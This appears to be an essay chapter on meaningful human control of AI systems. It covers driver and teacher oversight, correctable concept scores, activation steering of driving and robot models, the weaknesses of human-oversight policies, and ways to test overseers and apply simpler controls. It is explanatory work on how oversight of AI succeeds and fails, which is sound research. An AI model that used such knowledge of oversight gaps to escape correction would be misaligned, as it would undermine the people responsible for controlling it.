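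Tracing was also weak. They describe how a manufacturer can know the limits of its system and of drivers' attention, yet shift responsibility to drivers through terms and conditions. Drivers accept it but overestimate the car or their own ability to take over. In that case, nobody has both the understanding and a proper sense of responsibility.

### A supervised car and a supervised tutor

The same two conditions can be applied to a teacher who supervises an adaptive tutor.

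| Condition | Supervised Level 2 car | Supervised adaptive tutor |
|---|---|---|
| Tracking immediate reasons | Met when the car obeys the pedals and steering wheel | Met if the teacher can change the exercise or the estimate |
| Tracking longer-term reasons | Not met when the car misses a hazard and lets an inattentive driver continue | Not met when practice scores rise but the pupil can't solve problems alone |
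| Tracing | Weak if the maker knows the limits and the driver bears the responsibility | Weak if the supplier knows the error rates and the teacher bears the responsibility |

A teacher's longer-term aims are the hardest for an AI tutor to track. She wants her pupils to do fractions without help, but the program may respond only to whether they get the next answer right. The Turkish pupils who used ordinary ChatGPT did better in practice but worse in the test, as we would expect if the program failed to track the teacher's longer-term aim.

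The human tutors in the LearnLM trial did much better on tracing than the driver in the 2016 crash. They read each message, knew the mathematics, and knew they were responsible for what the pupil received. A teacher who sees only a dashboard of thirty estimates is closer to the driver's position.

Explanations contribute to the understanding that tracing requires, but they can't change which reasons a system responds to. In CW-Net's cyclist test, the safety driver learned from the display that the planner was not responding to the cyclist. The driver then understood the car better, but the planner still did not respond to the cyclist.

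*Reasons for meaningful human control* argues that the tracking condition, if it is supposed to help establish who is responsible, conflicts with moral theories on which reasons are agent-neutral, meaning that they apply to everyone alike. These include many versions of consequentialism, which judges actions by their results. On such a theory, if braking would save a cyclist, everyone has a reason to want the car to brake. The difficulty seems to be that a car could respond to this reason without responding to any particular person, so its behaviour would not show whose control it was under. The paper offers defenders of the theory of meaningful human control three ways forward. The objection matters less to an engineer who only wants the car to brake for cyclists.

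### When is an explanation also a handle?

Some explanations do give people a way to change the decision. A teacher who sees a mastery estimate of 0.33 can set it to 0.95, if the program lets her, and the program will then choose harder problems because it bases its choice on the estimate. A Shapley value can show a teacher that absences added 29 points to a pupil's predicted risk, but changing that value would alter only the explanation.

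The concept bottleneck models that Koh and colleagues introduced in 2020 give people this kind of control. If the network misses a bone spur on a knee X-ray, a doctor can correct its bone spur score, and the second part of the network recalculates how severe the arthritis is. Accuracy improved significantly when the researchers replaced wrong scores with correct ones from labels already in their data. They didn't test how well busy doctors would make those corrections.

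Leakage, in which a score carries information that its name does not suggest, makes such corrections less effective. Suppose a driving model chooses its speed in km/h from a red-light score *R* and a wet-road score *W*:

$$\text{speed}=50-20R-600\,(W-0.50)$$

During training, the wet-road score *W* has also come to carry information about traffic lights. It is 0.55 at a red light and 0.50 otherwise. At an ordinary red light, *R* is 1 and *W* is 0.55, so the speed is 50 − 20 − 30 = 0. One day glare hides the light, the model gives *R* = 0 and *W* = 0.50, and the planned speed stays at 50 km/h. If someone notices the mistake and sets *R* to 1, the speed falls only to 30 km/h. The remaining reduction depends on *W*, which someone correcting a missed red light would have no apparent reason to change.

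Engineers can reduce this problem by training the second part of the model on correct labels instead of the first part's scores, so that it never learns to use the hidden signal. The model may then be less accurate when nobody corrects it, because the second part wasn't trained on the first part's mistakes.

A control that lets people correct a system works just as well when the correction is wrong. The remote agent's wrong answer about the school bus in Austin played much the same role as a corrected concept score, and the Waymo car acted on it.

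### Steering a model from the inside

Most driving and robot models have no layer of named concepts. Researchers have therefore tried to find which of a model's activations, the internal numbers it computes for each input, they can use to control it. In activation steering, they overwrite some of these numbers while the model is running, which changes its behaviour without retraining.

Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, steered models that take in images and instructions and output a robot's movements. NVIDIA's Alpamayo models for driving are of the same type. The researchers found neurons associated with words such as "slow", "fast" or "low" and held them at a fixed value. In simulation, fixing the "fast" neurons produced movements that were on average 28% larger than fixing the "slow" ones.

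Results were uneven on a real robot arm, which carried a toy penguin to a basket ten times under each condition. The "low" neurons produced the lowest paths, but the "high" neurons made little difference. In a second task, the arm carried out only the unsteered movements while the researchers recorded what the steered model would have done. The "slow" neurons reduced the model's speed in those recordings, but the "fast" neurons had little effect. Häon and colleagues suggest that the model may already have represented its normal movements as high and fast.

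They also warn that a group of neurons can mix "slow and careful" with "slow and stuck", and that a neuron's meaning can change between tasks and models. An engineer who tried to make a car more cautious at junctions by adjusting those neurons might make it stop halfway across.

Two papers from 2026 apply related methods to driving. Both use a sparse autoencoder, a second network that re-expresses a model's activations as a longer list of numbers called features. Only a few features are active at a time, and each feature tends to respond to one kind of thing, so people can often name it.

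Motzkus and Bernhard (2026), in *Driving the Wrong Way*, added an autoencoder to existing driving models, just before the part that scores candidate paths. They estimated how much each feature affected each score, then checked the most promising features by replacing them with their average values and measuring what changed. Suppressing features associated with errors made the models better at avoiding collisions, staying in the drivable area and obeying traffic lights, without retraining.

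This is good evidence that some features that describe a driving model's behaviour also affect it. But average scores can improve even when a change introduces new errors. A feature that makes a car brake for shadows might also help it brake for people in dark clothing, so an engineer who suppressed it would need to test both situations.

Gagvani, Namikas and colleagues (2026) built a simple single-camera driving model in *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving*. Turning individual features up or down moved the planned path sideways, changed its curvature or altered the braking, and larger adjustments had larger effects in the same direction. The researchers tested each feature in the scenes where it was most active and measured the planned path, so it is unclear how a moving car would respond to the same adjustments on an unfamiliar road.

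Gagvani and colleagues' study also shows how easily a label can mislead. The features fell into groups that indicated with 98.3% accuracy whether the car was going left, right or straight on. But the model receives the route instruction as an input, so the features could reflect that instruction and reveal little about how the model processes images of the road. When they varied the inputs separately, the camera image accounted for 14.3% of the variation in the features on its own, and for another 18.5% in combination with the instruction and the car's recent motion. The remaining two-thirds did not depend on the image.

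### Readable features and side effects

Information can be easy to read inside a model and still have little influence on what the model does. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (Grant, Zhao and Wang, 2026) studied five robot models that take instructions and found the instruction in the activations of all five. Four of them gave it less weight than the camera image whenever the scene alone made the goal clear. One model completed 99.2% of one set of these tasks with the instruction and 96.0% without it. On another set, where the model needed the instruction, its success rate fell from 98.8% to 12.0% without it. An engineer who found the instruction in the activations during the first set of tasks could easily have overestimated its importance.

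Grant and colleagues also recorded a model's activations during one task and injected them while the robot was attempting another. One model repeated the movements of the recorded task in 99.6% of 1,968 episodes, and two others did so in 52.1% and 57.0% of episodes. In a test with a real robot, the researchers moved the target block 10 to 15 centimetres. The arm still went to the old position in all 50 attempts and closed its hand on the wrong block or on empty air.

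The researchers had almost complete control over that arm in one sense, because the activations they injected determined where it went. But the arm failed the tracking condition, because the block was the reason for going there and the arm did not adjust when the block had moved. A car that followed an injected "turn left" in the same way would turn left even if the road went straight.

A tool for reading a model can impair its performance. Grant and colleagues replaced a robot model's activations with an autoencoder's reconstruction of them. The reconstruction preserved more than 95% of the variation in the originals, but the robot's success rate fell from 89.9% to 3.3%. The autoencoder had averaged the activations over 50 parts of a planned movement, which removed the differences between approaching an object, handling it and finishing. An autoencoder that treated each part separately avoided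 the problem in that model.

Buijsman points out that changes to a network's internal values do not always have the intended effect, because its parts interact in so many ways. *Closed-Loop Neural Activation Control in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tries to limit unintended effects by replacing a fixed steering strength with a controller that adjusts the strength from moment to moment. The controller learns to produce the desired change while letting the robot finish its task.

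Steering also requires access to the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, and *Mechanistic Finetuning of Vision-Language-Action Models via Few-Shot Demonstrations* (2025) notes that closed models may not allow this. Drivers and teachers therefore can't use it, and they would rarely have the time or skill even if they could. For now, a manufacturer's engineers might use it to redesign a system, but they would have to test the result as thoroughly as any other software change.

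### Overseers who cannot do the job

If people often fail to correct AI systems, laws that rely on them to do so may offer little protection. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies that call for people to oversee government algorithms. He argues that the evidence shows people are unable to perform the oversight expected of them. He also thinks the policies do harm, because the assurance that somebody will catch the mistakes makes it easier for governments to adopt flawed algorithms.

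Green would require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all and to provide evidence that its proposed form of oversight works. The public could then review the case before the agency went ahead. Article 14 of the EU AI Act is less demanding. It requires that overseers be able to understand and stop a high-risk system, but they could have those abilities and still miss most errors.

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Madeleine Clare Elish compares the human operator of an automated system to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the people inside. Blame for a failure falls on the operator, who may have had little control over what happened, and this protects the technology and its makers. One of her cases is the 2009 crash of Air France flight 447. The autopilot disconnected after ice affected the speed sensors, and pilots who had relied on automation for most of their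 flying had to handle a confusing emergency by hand.

The Uber crash in Tempe partly fits her description. Prosecutors decided in 2019 that they had no basis for criminal charges against Uber. The operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of supervised probation. Some of the blame was fair, because the operator had been looking at her phone and had a working brake. But Uber had chosen to delay the car's emergency braking and to rely on one person to stay alert through long, uneventful drives.

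Explanations could make this problem worse by making people seem more responsible without giving them any more control. Suppose a car displays a small icon whenever it is unsure about an object, and a driver misses the icon and crashes. The manufacturer can argue that she was warned, even if the icon appeared too late for anybody to respond. A school could also point out that a teacher had seen the reasons for a risk score before she approved it.

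### Testing the overseer

One reply to Green is that much human oversight fails because nobody designed it properly, and that better designs can be tested like any other safety measure. Airports have tested security screeners for years with software that inserts images of weapons into X-rays of real luggage, so managers can see how many each screener catches. A school could plant wrong marks among an AI grader's results and count how many of them teachers correct. Planting errors in a car on a public road would be dangerous, but researchers can do it in a simulator or on a closed track.

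A useful test would measure each step from noticing an error to correcting it separately, because the remedies differ. If drivers notice errors but act too late, the manufacturer should give them more time or let the car slow down by itself. If teachers see wrong estimates but can't change them, the program should let them enter corrections. Feng recommends judging driver assistance by drivers' comprehension, appropriate reliance and ability to take the required action in time. Feng also proposes randomised comparisons in which the car sometimes gives no message, since a message may seem helpful only because the car sent it in easier situations.

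These tests need a fair number of planted errors. If a teacher catches 15 of 20, her true detection rate could plausibly be from about 51% to 91%. If she catches 150 of 200, the range narrows to about 68% to 81%. Overseers who know about the test may also be unusually alert during it and less careful once it ends.

This reply shares much with Green's argument, since he too wants evidence that oversight works before anyone relies on it. The disagreement is over how likely oversight is to pass such a test. It seems most likely to pass where the person has time, knows the subject and can see the evidence, as the LearnLM tutors did, and least likely where errors are rare and the person has about a second to react. If oversight fails the test, the system needs other controls or should not be in use.

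### Controls that need no explanation

Many controls work even if nobody knows why a system makes mistakes. With braking at 7 m/s², a car needs about 14 metres to stop from 50 km/h but only 5 metres from 30 km/h. A lower speed limit therefore raises the chance of acting in time after the car has missed a pedestrian, whether the cause was glare, a software fault or an unusual coat.

| Control | What it does without an explanation | What an explanation could add |
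|---|---|---|
| Speed limit | Shortens the stopping distance and makes crashes less severe | Whether the errors become less likely at lower speeds |
| Restricted operating area | Keeps the car away from places where it has failed | Which other places have the same cause of failure |
| Rule-based braking | Stops the car when something gets too close | Why the planner allowed it to get so close |
| Content limits | Stop a chatbot from giving a full answer before the pupil has tried | Whether a blocked reply was harmful or useful |
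| Off switch | Ends the system's operation | What engineers must repair before switching it on again |

These controls also fit the theory of meaningful human control. A speed limiter makes a car respond to a lawmaker's reasons, even though the lawmaker is absent. Engineers can usually check a simple rule more thoroughly than a large neural network.

But each of these controls has weaknesses. Rule-based braking can't respond to an object the sensors miss, and if it is too sensitive, it brakes when there is no hazard. A content limit might block a biology lesson because of a word it was meant to catch in other contexts. A teacher can switch off a tutoring program and hand out worksheets, but a car that stops when switched off may be on a level crossing or in the fast lane of a motorway. Designers therefore have to decide in advance what "off" means for a moving car.

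Explanations are most useful here for choosing the right control and making it no stricter than necessary. In the CW-Net tests, a car that stopped for no reason near a traffic cone went on stopping after the researchers had removed the cone. Banning the car from roadworks would have closed many routes to the company without fixing the fault. If engineers know that low sun causes an error, they can restrict the car for an hour or two around sunrise and sunset instead of taking it off the road all day.

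Knowing the cause of an error also helps engineers decide when to lift a restriction. They can fix the error and then test the situations in which it used to occur. Without knowing the cause, they can still lift the restriction after enough driving without a failure, but for a rare fault this could take millions of miles.
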